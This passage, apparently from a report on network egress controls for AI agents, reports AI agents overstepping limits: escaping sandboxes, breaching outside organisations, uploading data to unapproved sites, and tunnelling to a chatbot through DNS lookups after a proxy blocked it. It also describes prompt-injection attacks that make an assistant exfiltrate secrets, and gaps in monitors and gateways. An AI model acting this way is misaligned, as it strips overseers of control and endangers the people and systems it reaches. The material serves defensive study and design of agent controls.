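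The trial can also teach the company the wrong list. Suppose the invoice agent runs once a night for 14 nights under Audit:

| Destination | Nights seen | Likely reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance API | 14 | Reading statements | Permit |
| Vendor API | 14 | Checking payments | Permit |
| Usage-reporting host | 14 | A software library reports to its maker | Refuse, and turn the reports off |
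| Unknown upload host | 1 | A link in one vendor's invoice | Refuse, and investigate |
| Tax authority | 0 | The quarterly return | Permit if the agent's owner confirms the need |

A tool that permitted whatever appeared on most nights would allow the usage-reporting host and leave out the tax authority. It would reject the upload host only because the attacker sent just one invoice. If an invoice had contained the same link every night, the tool would have allowed that host too. Someone still has to decide which hosts the agent should be allowed to reach, because frequency only shows how often it contacts them.

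Longer trials find more of the rare destinations. If each run independently needs a destination with probability p, the chance of missing it in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 2% of runs need a destination, a trial of 50 runs has about a 36% chance of missing it, and the company would need 149 runs to bring that chance below 5%. The tax authority is harder to find than these figures suggest, because its use depends on the calendar and any trial that ends before the quarterly return will miss it.

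Replaying recorded requests tests a draft policy without creating new exposure. AI Agent Assembly, a policy tool for agents, can replay requests from a file or evaluate live traffic for a fixed period, such as 60 seconds. In its sample output, the draft refuses both an upload to a host named "evil" and a request for a README file on GitHub because neither host is on the list. The tool can't distinguish the first refusal, which is obviously right, from the second, which may be a mistake.

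When a live trial is necessary, the company can use invented invoices and credentials that work only in a test system, and set an end date. It can also enforce some rules from the start. Aviatrix recommends deploying all of its firewall rules in monitor mode, then enforcing them one by one after checking them against production traffic. But the first of these rules denies known malicious destinations, and there is little reason to delay enforcing it. Enforcing a rule that allows traffic blocks nothing, so the trial ends only when the company enforces the rule that denies all other traffic.

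### When nobody can list the destinations

The strongest practical objection to allowlists is that agents discover many useful destinations only while working. The coding agent may find that an error is explained on the website of a library it has never used. A research agent's whole job may be to find sources nobody knew about. With a list fixed at startup, the company can either permit so many destinations that the list hardly restricts anything, or let tasks stall.

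A plain refusal makes matters worse, because a dropped connection doesn't tell the agent whether the destination is wrong, out of order or merely unapproved. The agent may give up, or it may look for a way around the block. On this argument, a refusal should be the start of a request for access:

1. The proxy refuses a connection to docs.example.net. Its answer gives the reason, the address of a request service and a signed reference to this refusal.
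2. The agent sends the reference to the service, which works out from it which agent wanted which destination.
3. A policy or a person decides, and sets an expiry time for any approval.
4. The agent tries again, and the proxy checks the current policy before connecting.
5. When the approval expires, the proxy refuses the destination again.

An existing internet standard, RFC 8908, could carry the first answer. It lets a laptop find out that a hotel's wifi requires a login and where the login page is. The fit is imperfect because hotel wifi blocks a whole device, while an egress policy varies by destination. A proxy also can't insert a message into an encrypted tunnel it doesn't decrypt, so the agent's software needs to know in advance where to ask.

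The signed reference ties an approval to one agent and one destination. Without it, a hijacked agent could get approval for a documentation site and use that approval to open a route to somewhere else. The person deciding should also see a description of the requested access taken from the destination or the policy, since a hijacked agent would write a persuasive reason. The agent must not follow instructions in any human-readable text that comes with the refusal.

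This gives the agent a way to ask, but something still has to answer. The possible responses to an unlisted destination have different costs.

| Response | Access to an unlisted destination | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Broader standing list | Immediate, if the wider list covers it | Every run keeps access it rarely needs |
| Grant for one task, with an expiry time | After a policy or model approves | Wrong guesses about what the task needs |
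| Human approval | After a person agrees | Delay and approval fatigue |
| No internet access | None | Failed tasks and outdated information |

Broadening an allowlist has no immediate downside, which is probably why lists tend to grow. GitLab, whose software hosts code and runs agents on it, points out that an agent that takes over a permitted service also gains that service's connections. Adding one host to the list can therefore let an agent reach more than one destination.

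### Grants for a single task

A temporary grant limits extra access to the task that needs it. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises documents but has permission to make network calls throughout its session. The paper's dataset labels each of 600 synthetic workplace tasks with the minimum permissions it needs from a list of 15. Building the dataset revealed realistic work that the invented company's written policy did not authorise. So a policy can omit permissions that tasks need, even when the tasks are known in advance.

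Several designs use a language model to work out the permissions. In *ClawGuard* (2026), a model reads the system prompt and the user's task and drafts lists of domains the agent must and must not contact. Its instructions are to leave anything ambiguous for the user to decide. The model doesn't see the web pages or files that the agent reads later, so an injection in those can't widen the permissions.

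*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) examines a riskier arrangement, in which the agent submits its own goal and a model writes a policy for it on the spot. A malicious agent could word its goal to get more access than it needs. The paper also warns that a simple version of the model can't recognise gaps in its own knowledge and may confidently approve something dangerous. The design checks that the policy has valid syntax before issuing a token, but this wouldn't catch either problem. A company using this approach should take the task description from the user or the launching system, and keep the policy within the organisation's ceiling.

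*ActGov* (2026) restricts the model to proposing rules before deployment. A solver then searches for conflicts and gaps in the rules. Records of harmless tasks reveal rules that are too strict, and observed failures reveal missing ones. Some rules apply to every task, such as a ban on outbound actions derived from injected content.

Expiry reduces exposure between tasks but not during them. If the coding agent needs docs.example.net for 20 minutes, a 20-minute grant is open for 1/2,160 as long as a 30-day rule. But if the documentation contains the injection, the agent will read it while the route is still open.

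A fixed time limit is also only a guess at how long the task will take. Cloudflare says an operator can invalidate an agent's identity token once its workflow finishes, so access would end with the task. Agents Playbook describes an override for one-off needs such as debugging. It is much like the one Priya used during the outage, and an administrator can also revoke it early.

### Human approval and no internet access

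People can judge unusual requests better than a fixed rule can, but they don't have time for many. If forty runs of the coding agent each ask for three new destinations a day, somebody has to answer 120 requests, which takes four hours at two minutes each. Reviewers under that pressure are likely to approve by habit, and the 93% approval rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code is consistent with this.

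The company could reduce the number of approvals by approving a destination once for all of the coding agent's runs. This replaces a temporary grant with a standing allowlist entry, so it suits destinations the agent will need regularly.

Some products ask for approval only when an agent's behaviour changes. An optional feature in Permit's egress proxy, described in *Security*, makes each agent declare its task in exactly twelve distinct words. If the declared intent changes sharply, the proxy blocks the agent until a person re-approves it. When an agent acts under someone's authority, only that person's account can use the approval page. This should produce far fewer prompts than approving each destination, but a hijacked agent could keep declaring its old task.

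Removing internet access avoids approvals. The coding agent could install packages from an internal copy and read saved documentation, but it couldn't look up a security flaw announced that morning. Cached search is a partial substitute, although the query still goes to the search provider.

For most agents, it probably makes sense to combine a short standing list with task grants for destinations the company already knows and human approval for destinations that are new to it. An agent that reads strangers' messages and holds valuable records may be safer with no internet access.

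### Stripe's review of agent services

At Stripe, the payments company that wrote Smokescreen, a person reviews an agent's network access earlier, when a developer sets it up. Andrew Bullen, who leads Stripe's AI security team, presented the approach in March 2026. According to *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta (Without Ruining Your Agents)*, a summary based on his slides and a transcript, Stripe chose to restrict outbound communication because many of its agents need the other two parts of the lethal trifecta.

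Stripe first identifies which of its services are agents. Every agent has to call a language model, and Stripe routes those calls through a known proxy, so it can tag any service that uses the proxy. When a developer changes code to give a tagged service outbound access, a check in continuous integration (CI), the system that tests changes before they take effect, requires an escalated review. Smokescreen then controls the outbound traffic itself.

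The tag is useful because developers don't have to declare that they have built an agent. It would miss a service that runs its own model or calls one by another route, so it works only if the network blocks those routes. It also identifies services, not individual runs. For the invented company, the tag would show that the coding agent needs an egress policy, but the proxy would still need a certificate or something similar to recognise run 4127.

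*Breaking the Lethal Trifecta* (Bullen, 2026), the abstract for a later version of the talk, confirms the main elements: controlled egress, human confirmation and checks in CI. It mentions tool annotations in connection with CI, but only the summary describes the tags for agent services. Neither source reports how many requests reviewers refused or whether the controls stopped an attack.

Stripe gives agents cached search results from OpenAI, so a search doesn't make the agent contact outside sites. Bullen conceded that this doesn't really make anything safer, because the data then leaves through OpenAI instead. It does let Stripe trust one known company rather than the whole web.

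Bullen also described people who, after too many interruptions, turned on a setting that skips all permission checks. Stripe's remedies include batching non-urgent confirmations and letting agents make reversible changes immediately, with an option to undo them. Undoing doesn't work for egress, because nobody can recall data that has reached a stranger's server. Requests to send data out should therefore wait for a decision, even if other actions don't.

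Stripe uses annotations on each tool to decide which actions need human review. Agents that write their own code can call an API without using a tool, so the annotations don't cover those calls. In March, Stripe was still working on a proxy for connections leaving these agents' sandboxes, with similar annotations on the APIs the agents call.

### Keeping policies under version control

After a policy goes into force, the company should review changes to it as it reviews changes to code. A version control system records who proposed each change and who approved it, and can restore the previous version. For example, Omar might propose this addition for the coding agent:

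```
  coding-agent:
    allow:
      - github.com
+     - docs.example.net   # owner: omar; ticket 812; review by 2027-01-07
```

The comment gives a later reviewer someone to ask and a date by which to ask.

GitLab enforces part of this procedure. A project's sandbox configuration is stored in its code repository, but GitLab reads it only from the default branch, so an edit has no effect until someone merges it. An agent that can push to its own branch but not merge can propose a wider allowlist but can't use it. An agent with permission to merge could approve its own access.

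Even a reviewed file may not match the network access an agent has. GitLab's sandbox always allows four destinations, including the company's own GitLab server, regardless of the file's contents. If the sandbox can't start, the agent's job runs without the network rules, and the only sign is a warning in the log. Since version 19.6, an administrator can make such jobs fail instead. This setting can't guarantee isolation for projects with custom container images, because it checks for the sandbox program and those projects supply their own copy. GitLab recommends testing the rules with a job that prints evidence of what it could reach.

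Large companies also have to apply one policy at many enforcement points. *Centralizing Egress Access Controls Across a Hybrid Environment* summarises a 2025 talk by Ramesh Ramani, a security engineer at the payments company Block. Block's system manages groups in a structured repository, uses a language model to help validate changes, and deploys rules automatically across several clouds and its own data centres. This keeps the rules consistent across environments, but it also spreads a bad change to all of them. Replaying a fixed set of requests before each release, some that the policy must allow and some that it must block, would catch many such errors.

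Palantir's data platform, also called Foundry, is stricter. According to Palantir's *Configure network egress*, an administrator can revoke a policy, but nobody can delete it or change its destination after it is created. This makes small corrections tedious, but a policy named in an old audit record still refers to the same destination.

### New subagents and unused permissions

A subagent may not exist when the company writes its policies. The system that launches it can let it reach only the destinations that appear both on its parent's allowlist and in a reviewed template for its kind of task. If there is no template for that kind of task, the subagent can't reach any destinations until someone writes one.

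Bernstein, a program that coordinates agents, refuses to start an agent whose tools together complete the lethal trifecta. Its operators label each tool with the parts of the trifecta it provides, and Bernstein checks the combined labels before starting the agent. The check relies on correct labels rather than on the model's behaviour. It may miss a trifecta split between two agents, such as a subagent that only reads web pages and a parent that holds private data and can send it out.

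Permissions also stay on the list after agents stop needing them. The allow records show when each agent last used each destination, so the company could list every entry that has gone unused for 90 days. Deleting them all automatically would repeat the mistake of the 14-night trial, because a destination used only for an annual tax filing would look unused for most of the year. The named owner should confirm each removal.

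Observe-only mode is much safer for removing allowlist entries than it was for writing the first draft. If the company marks docs.example.net as "would deny" for a month before removing it, the agent gains no new access, and any attempt to use the site shows that someone still needs it.

### Revocation and open tunnels

Removing a rule may not close connections that are already open. Suppose run 4127 opens an encrypted tunnel to github.com at 14:00, and Priya removes github.com from the run's allowlist at 14:07. If the company uses Permit's proxy without decryption, only the client or an idle timeout will end that tunnel, according to *Security*.

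An idle timeout doesn't limit how long a tunnel can stay open. With a timeout of five minutes, an agent that sends a few bytes every four minutes can keep the tunnel open all afternoon. The proxy could also close every tunnel after 30 minutes regardless of activity, though this would occasionally interrupt a download.

In an emergency, Priya shouldn't wait for either limit. The order of her actions matters:

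1. Remove the rule and cancel any temporary grants for the same destination.
2. Confirm that every enforcement point has the new policy.
3. Close the agent's open connections, or stop its sandbox.
4. Cancel tokens that the agent or its subagents could still use at the destination.
5. Send a new test request under the agent's identity and confirm that the proxy refuses it.

If she closed the connections first, the agent could reconnect before the new policy arrived. A refused test request shows only that new connections fail, so she should also check the proxy's list of open connections for any that were not closed.

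## What evidence is there that these controls work?

A refused test request shows that a proxy is applying its rules, but only an experiment can show whether those rules prevent data leaks when an attacker controls the agent. Four recent experiments each test part of this setup, and several incidents in 2026 show what agents did when no attacker was involved.

### An allowlist against a hijacked agent

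The most direct test of an allowlist is *Silent Egress*, by Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026). They built an assistant that previews web pages automatically, then gave it pages containing instructions to send a secret to their own server. The assistant used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The user always asked for a summary of the page, and the secret was already in the text the model was reading.

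The researchers varied where the instructions appeared (the page's title, description, body or link text), how the agent reached the page (directly or through redirects) and how it was told to send the secret (whole or in four pieces). They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs. The agent contacted the researchers' server in 423 of these runs (88.1%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply to the user looked harmless, so a filter that checked only replies would have missed them. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

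Across all 16 results combined, the attack succeeded in 238 of 240 runs when the instructions asked for the whole secret, and in 185 of 240 when they asked for pieces. Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to notice, since four characters can pass for ordinary usage data. Sensitive data was recognisable in the first request in 26.3% of the split runs and 96.7% of the others. The paper reports only 15.8% for the first three requests of the split runs, which can't be right under its own definition, because anything found in the first request also counts as found in the first three. The mistake doesn't affect the count of successful attacks, but the measures of partial leakage should be read with caution.

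To compare defences, the researchers repeated one simple attack 30 times under each of them. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which a request got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the system prompt | 20 | 20 |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Warning and tags | 17 | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | 30 | 0 |
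| Filter for suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |

With the allowlist, the injection succeeded every time, but the data never left. The allowlist kept working after the attacker had taken over the agent, as Narasimha's design requires.

The zero is less impressive as a statistic because the attacker's domain wasn't among the four on the allowlist. A strict comparison was bound to refuse it, however many times the test was run. Lan and colleagues chose a domain that was clearly outside the list, and they concede that a real attacker could send data through a compromised legitimate site or a redirect on a trusted one. Although they call the allowlist a network-layer defence, the check ran when the agent used its web-request tool, so a script that opened its own connection might have bypassed it.

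The setup also favoured the attacker by using a minimal system prompt and a weak model, so 88.1% is a poor estimate of the risk to a commercial agent. The authors argue that stronger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they did not test any.

Two filters that inspected the content of requests also let nothing through, though these results are harder to interpret. One filter blocked random-looking values such as access keys, and the agent made no attempts while it was in place. The paper suggests that the model avoids such values when monitoring is active, but the filter as described acts on finished requests, so it is unclear how the model could have known about it.

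### Filtering messages instead of destinations

An allowlist can't stop an agent from oversharing with a permitted destination. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) tested a defence against this in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*. In their tests, a personal assistant arranges something like a holiday by exchanging messages with a company's agent, which may try to extract private details or talk the assistant into a bad decision.

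The design puts a filter on each side of the assistant. One filter makes the user's personal data less precise before the assistant sees it. For example, it replaces a home address with "departing from the Paris area", so the assistant never has the address and can't reveal it.

The other filter handles incoming messages:

1. A language model converts the message into fixed fields, such as a price per night or a room type.
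2. Ordinary code removes any field or value that the format doesn't allow.
3. Names become neutral labels such as "hotel_1", because a name could otherwise contain an instruction.

Urgent or flattering language has no field to go in, so it doesn't reach the assistant. If the language model in the first step makes a mistake, or someone manipulates it, the code in the second step still applies.

The test used 864 attacks across travel, property and insurance, with 12 invented users and four models. For GPT-5, the success rate fell from 84% to 10% for attacks on privacy and from 60% to 3% for attacks on the assistant's decisions and actions. The quality of completed tasks stayed the same or improved.

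These large reductions come from tasks where somebody can list the fields in advance. Abdelnabi and colleagues say the incoming filter wouldn't work for a general-purpose application such as a search engine, whose model has to read ordinary text. The coding agent has the same problem when it reads documentation. The filter suits the invoice agent better, since most invoices contain the same few items. Neither filter restricts which hosts an agent can contact, so the study supports adding content rules to an allowlist but doesn't test the allowlist itself.

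The literature on this subject may be thin. In a July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi sorted 39 papers into 17 categories and placed only one under network egress control. The description of that paper matches the study by Abdelnabi and colleagues, which is about filtering messages rather than destinations. The survey is weak evidence that nobody has studied the subject, because the search terms Rashidi lists include "sandbox" and "access control" but not "egress", and Rashidi acknowledges that a category with one paper may reflect an incomplete search.

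The survey also reports evidence for default deny, although it concerns shell commands rather than network destinations. The ShellSieve project collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and had a language model look for ways around them. Depending on the kind of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, and a list of forbidden hosts has the same basic weakness.

### Which actions a control checks

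An allowlist has no effect on a request that never reaches the enforcement point. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) measured how much agent activity different controls check. An agent's software replayed 15 fixed actions, including tool calls, file writes and direct network connections, under eight arrangements of controls. A separate sensor in the operating system's kernel recorded what happened, so the results didn't depend on each control's own log.

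For network traffic, the main results were as follows:

| Arrangement | Tool calls over HTTP | Calls to tool servers on the same machine | Direct connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway alone | Checked | Missed | Missed |
| Gateway, with direct connections blocked | Checked | Missed | Blocked |
| Same, with local tool servers also routed through the gateway | Checked | Checked | Blocked |
| Gateway and permission checks in the agent's software | Checked | Checked | Missed |
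| ActPlane, a kernel-level control | Missed | Missed | One of two checked |

If a company installs a gateway but leaves direct connections open, the gateway controls tool calls, but the agent can still contact any host from a script. Blocking direct connections closes that route, which permission checks inside the agent's software don't do. The kernel sensor confirmed that the blocked connections failed. This is the best measured support for the advice to stop traffic from bypassing the proxy.

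A control in the kernel can still miss traffic. ActPlane missed all seven tool calls and one of the two direct connections because it had no hook for those operations. Kernel records also don't show which tool or session made a connection, so a per-agent rule in the kernel needs another way to identify the agent, such as a separate sandbox for each one.

Toyoda and colleagues also classified existing products, mostly from documentation, and found that they concentrate in the arrangements with narrower coverage. Their replay involved no language model or attacker, and it exercised only four of the 15 routes they identified by which an agent can act. They counted an action as "checked" if a control evaluated it, even if the decision was wrong. The study can therefore show that a control has a gap, but a control with no gap could still apply a bad list.

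Products have had similar gaps. *Silent Egress: The Attack Surface You Didn't Build*, a blog post about the eBay study and later incidents, describes two flaws in Docker's sandbox for untrusted programs, which Docker disclosed in June 2026. In one, the sandbox applied its allowlist to web traffic but not to name lookups. In the other, a block on a different network protocol disappeared when Docker restarted. Docker rated both medium severity. A better list of web destinations would not have helped in either case.

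### Tether's test of destinations and data together

A hostname rule gives the same answer whatever data a request contains. Tether, a research system from Google, also considers where the data came from. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give the example of an agent that may send status reports to api.github.com but must not send the company's server inventory there:

1. The agent uploads a harmless report, and Tether allows it.
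2. The agent copies the inventory over the report. Tether allows this too, but marks the report as sensitive.
3. The agent repeats the upload command from the first step, and Tether refuses.

An allowlist containing api.github.com would permit both uploads. To tell them apart, Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records which files the command reads and writes. It holds outgoing requests at a local proxy until it has checked the command's effects against the policy. If the policy forbids any of those effects, Tether discards the file changes and the requests.

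The researchers replayed recorded agent work from two benchmarks in system administration and software engineering. Some recordings contained only a legitimate task, and others also contained a harmful one. They compared Tether with the auto mode in Claude Code, where a language model decides whether an action is safe.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked by mistake (of 1,590) |
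|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode with its default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy as text | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

With the written policy, auto mode made fewer mistakes on harmless work than Tether did. But it missed 37 harmful runs, partly because it was inconsistent about requests to hosts that weren't on the list. This inconsistency is a good reason to check hostnames in ordinary code, which applies a list the same way every time.

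The 100% covers only runs whose actions Tether can model. The test excluded background processes, databases, and attacks that can be detected only by understanding the content, such as malicious code in a file the agent may edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that attacks or tasks that require inspecting content in this way make up 28.2% of one benchmark and 22.1% of the other. They also refined the policy by checking it against benchmark recordings, so it may cause more false alarms on unfamiliar work. The test replayed the agents' actions, so the agents couldn't change their approach after a refusal.

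A smaller experiment did use an agent that adapted. The researchers told it to get past Tether in ten tasks. As they fixed the gaps it found over three versions, its success rate fell from 40% to zero. This is a sensible way to improve a control, although another attacker might find gaps that this agent missed.

Tether's host lists are narrower than one list per agent, because the researchers set the permitted hosts for each task from its description. Seven of the 74 false alarms involved hosts that the task hadn't declared, a rate of 0.4% of the harmless runs. Most of the rest came from edits to protected files or searches that happened to open secret files. Narrow host lists apparently caused little disruption when someone based them on the task description. But many of Tether's 24 rules cover files and privileges, and the results don't show how many attacks the host rules stopped.

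### Shared and separate allowlists

Neither these four experiments nor the benchmark for Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement compared one shared allowlist with a separate list for each agent. Lan and colleagues tested one agent with one list, Abdelnabi and colleagues filtered messages, Toyoda and colleagues measured coverage, and Tether used a list for each task but didn't test a merged one. The argument for separate lists is still based on the principle of least privilege and on arithmetic, such as the drop from 24 agent–destination pairs to 10 at the invented company.

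Part of that case hardly needs an experiment. A hijacked invoice agent could upload to github.com under the shared list but not under its own list. This follows from the rules, just as the zero in the eBay study did.

An experiment would have to measure how often separate lists for each agent block an attack that a shared list would allow. They can do this only when the attacker uses a destination that another agent needs and the hijacked agent doesn't. Attackers may mostly use their own domains, which both kinds of list would block, or services that the hijacked agent needs, which both would allow. Separate lists also give administrators more to maintain and more places to make mistakes. Without figures for either effect, a company can be confident that separate lists allow each agent fewer destinations, but can't say how many incidents they would prevent.

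### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, agents from several AI companies contacted systems they shouldn't have. These cases are less controlled than the experiments, but they involve capable models and real networks.

The best-known incident began on 11 July, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summarises OpenAI's explanation that the models used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's August technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later.

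Per-agent allowlists would probably not have prevented the escape. A sealed sandbox already permits no outside destinations, so each agent's list would also have been empty, and it was the enforcement that failed. Per-agent identities could still have helped after the escape. A second enforcement point outside the sandbox could have blocked traffic between agents that were supposed to be isolated, and OpenAI could have used its log to find out sooner whose agents were responsible.

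OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own evaluations, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April, and that a malicious Python package from one model, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. The tests deliberately used models without their cyber safeguards. They ran in an outside company's environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Claude had been told it had no internet access, and in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

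Default deny would plausibly have prevented these breaches, because the tests were supposed to run offline and needed no outside hosts except the model's API. Separate identities would have added little if every agent in the environment had the same short list of allowed hosts, but more if the tests had shared a network with agents that needed the internet. But someone can also leave a per-agent policy open. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and now asks its testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation.

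Anthropic's new default for such tests resembles a one-entry allowlist with credential injection. The environment may connect only to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside it. Anthropic also reports that, as a result of a security effort that began in April, its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default and its internal services must verify each other's identity. These decisions show what a company with direct experience considers worthwhile, but they don't measure how well the controls work. Anthropic's controls also couldn't protect an environment that another company ran.

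On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The model was again running without cyber safeguards, but this time its internet access was intentional.

A list tied to the agent's identity could have changed more in this incident than in the others. The institute could have limited this agent to the exercise's hosts while its other agents kept the access they needed. The list would have failed if the exercise needed the open web, or if the unauthorised actions took place on permitted hosts. Anthropic's account doesn't identify the hosts. For tests that need internet access, Anthropic plans to work with evaluators to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its scope.

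The *Silent Egress* blog post quotes OpenAI's reports on several smaller cases from September. In one, a model in training uploaded records to a public text-sharing site to obtain a citation. In another, a model uploaded a photograph from its task to an image host to run an image search. Neither model had received an injected instruction. An allowlist without those sites would have blocked the uploads. Separate lists for each agent would have mattered if another agent had a legitimate use for the sites.

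In another case, on 20 September, a web proxy blocked an agent in a training run from reaching an outside chatbot. The agent then exchanged messages with the chatbot through DNS lookups, which OpenAI hadn't filtered properly. OpenAI had a detector for unusual lookups, but it didn't cover that environment. Another monitor had underestimated the seriousness of earlier attempts of this kind, sometimes because it treated a useless answer as a sign that the agent hadn't got out. OpenAI has since limited lookups to an approved list of domains. A per-agent web policy wouldn't have prevented the exchange unless it also covered DNS lookups.

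The software around an agent can also send data without the model choosing to. According to the blog post, a developer found that ZCode, a coding application from the Chinese company Z.ai, packaged a user's whole workspace and tried to send it to cloud storage run by Alibaba. The account is secondhand, but it shows where a separate list for each agent could help. A shared list would allow the upload if any other agent in the company stored files there.

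### If models could resist injection

Better models might make some of these controls less important. If an agent reliably ignored instructions in the pages it read, an attacker would find it harder to use its network access to harm its owner. In the eBay study, a plain warning stopped a third of the attacks on a small model, and a model trained to resist injection would presumably do better.

If a vendor reports no successful injections in 1,000 independent attempts against such a model, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that met 1,000 hostile pages might obey about three of them. Real attempts aren't independent, and Rashidi cites a recent finding that no injection defence catches everything when attackers adapt.

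Resistance to injection wouldn't have prevented the July incidents, because neither company's incidents required an injected instruction. METR found that the OpenAI agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. Anthropic attributes its own incidents partly to recklessness, meaning that the models were willing to take harmful actions to solve a narrow task, and partly to motivated reasoning about whether the systems they saw were real.

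Anthropic also tested one possible cause by deliberately training a model on 80 environments where cheating could earn a reward, then putting it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems, while publicly available models misbehaved less in the same tests. Training evidently makes a large difference, but Anthropic says its production models aren't perfectly aligned and that its review process let some flawed training environments through.

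Milder versions of the same problem occur in ordinary work. Rashidi describes a benchmark that counted unrequested actions in about 7,500 runs of 500 harmless tasks across four agent products. For Claude Code, the rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do. An agent that relies on one such sentence for restraint needs a limit set outside the prompt.

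An egress policy limits an agent's unrequested actions only when they need an unlisted destination. According to Rashidi, the benchmark didn't test whether any of the surveyed access controls would have caught the unrequested actions it recorded.
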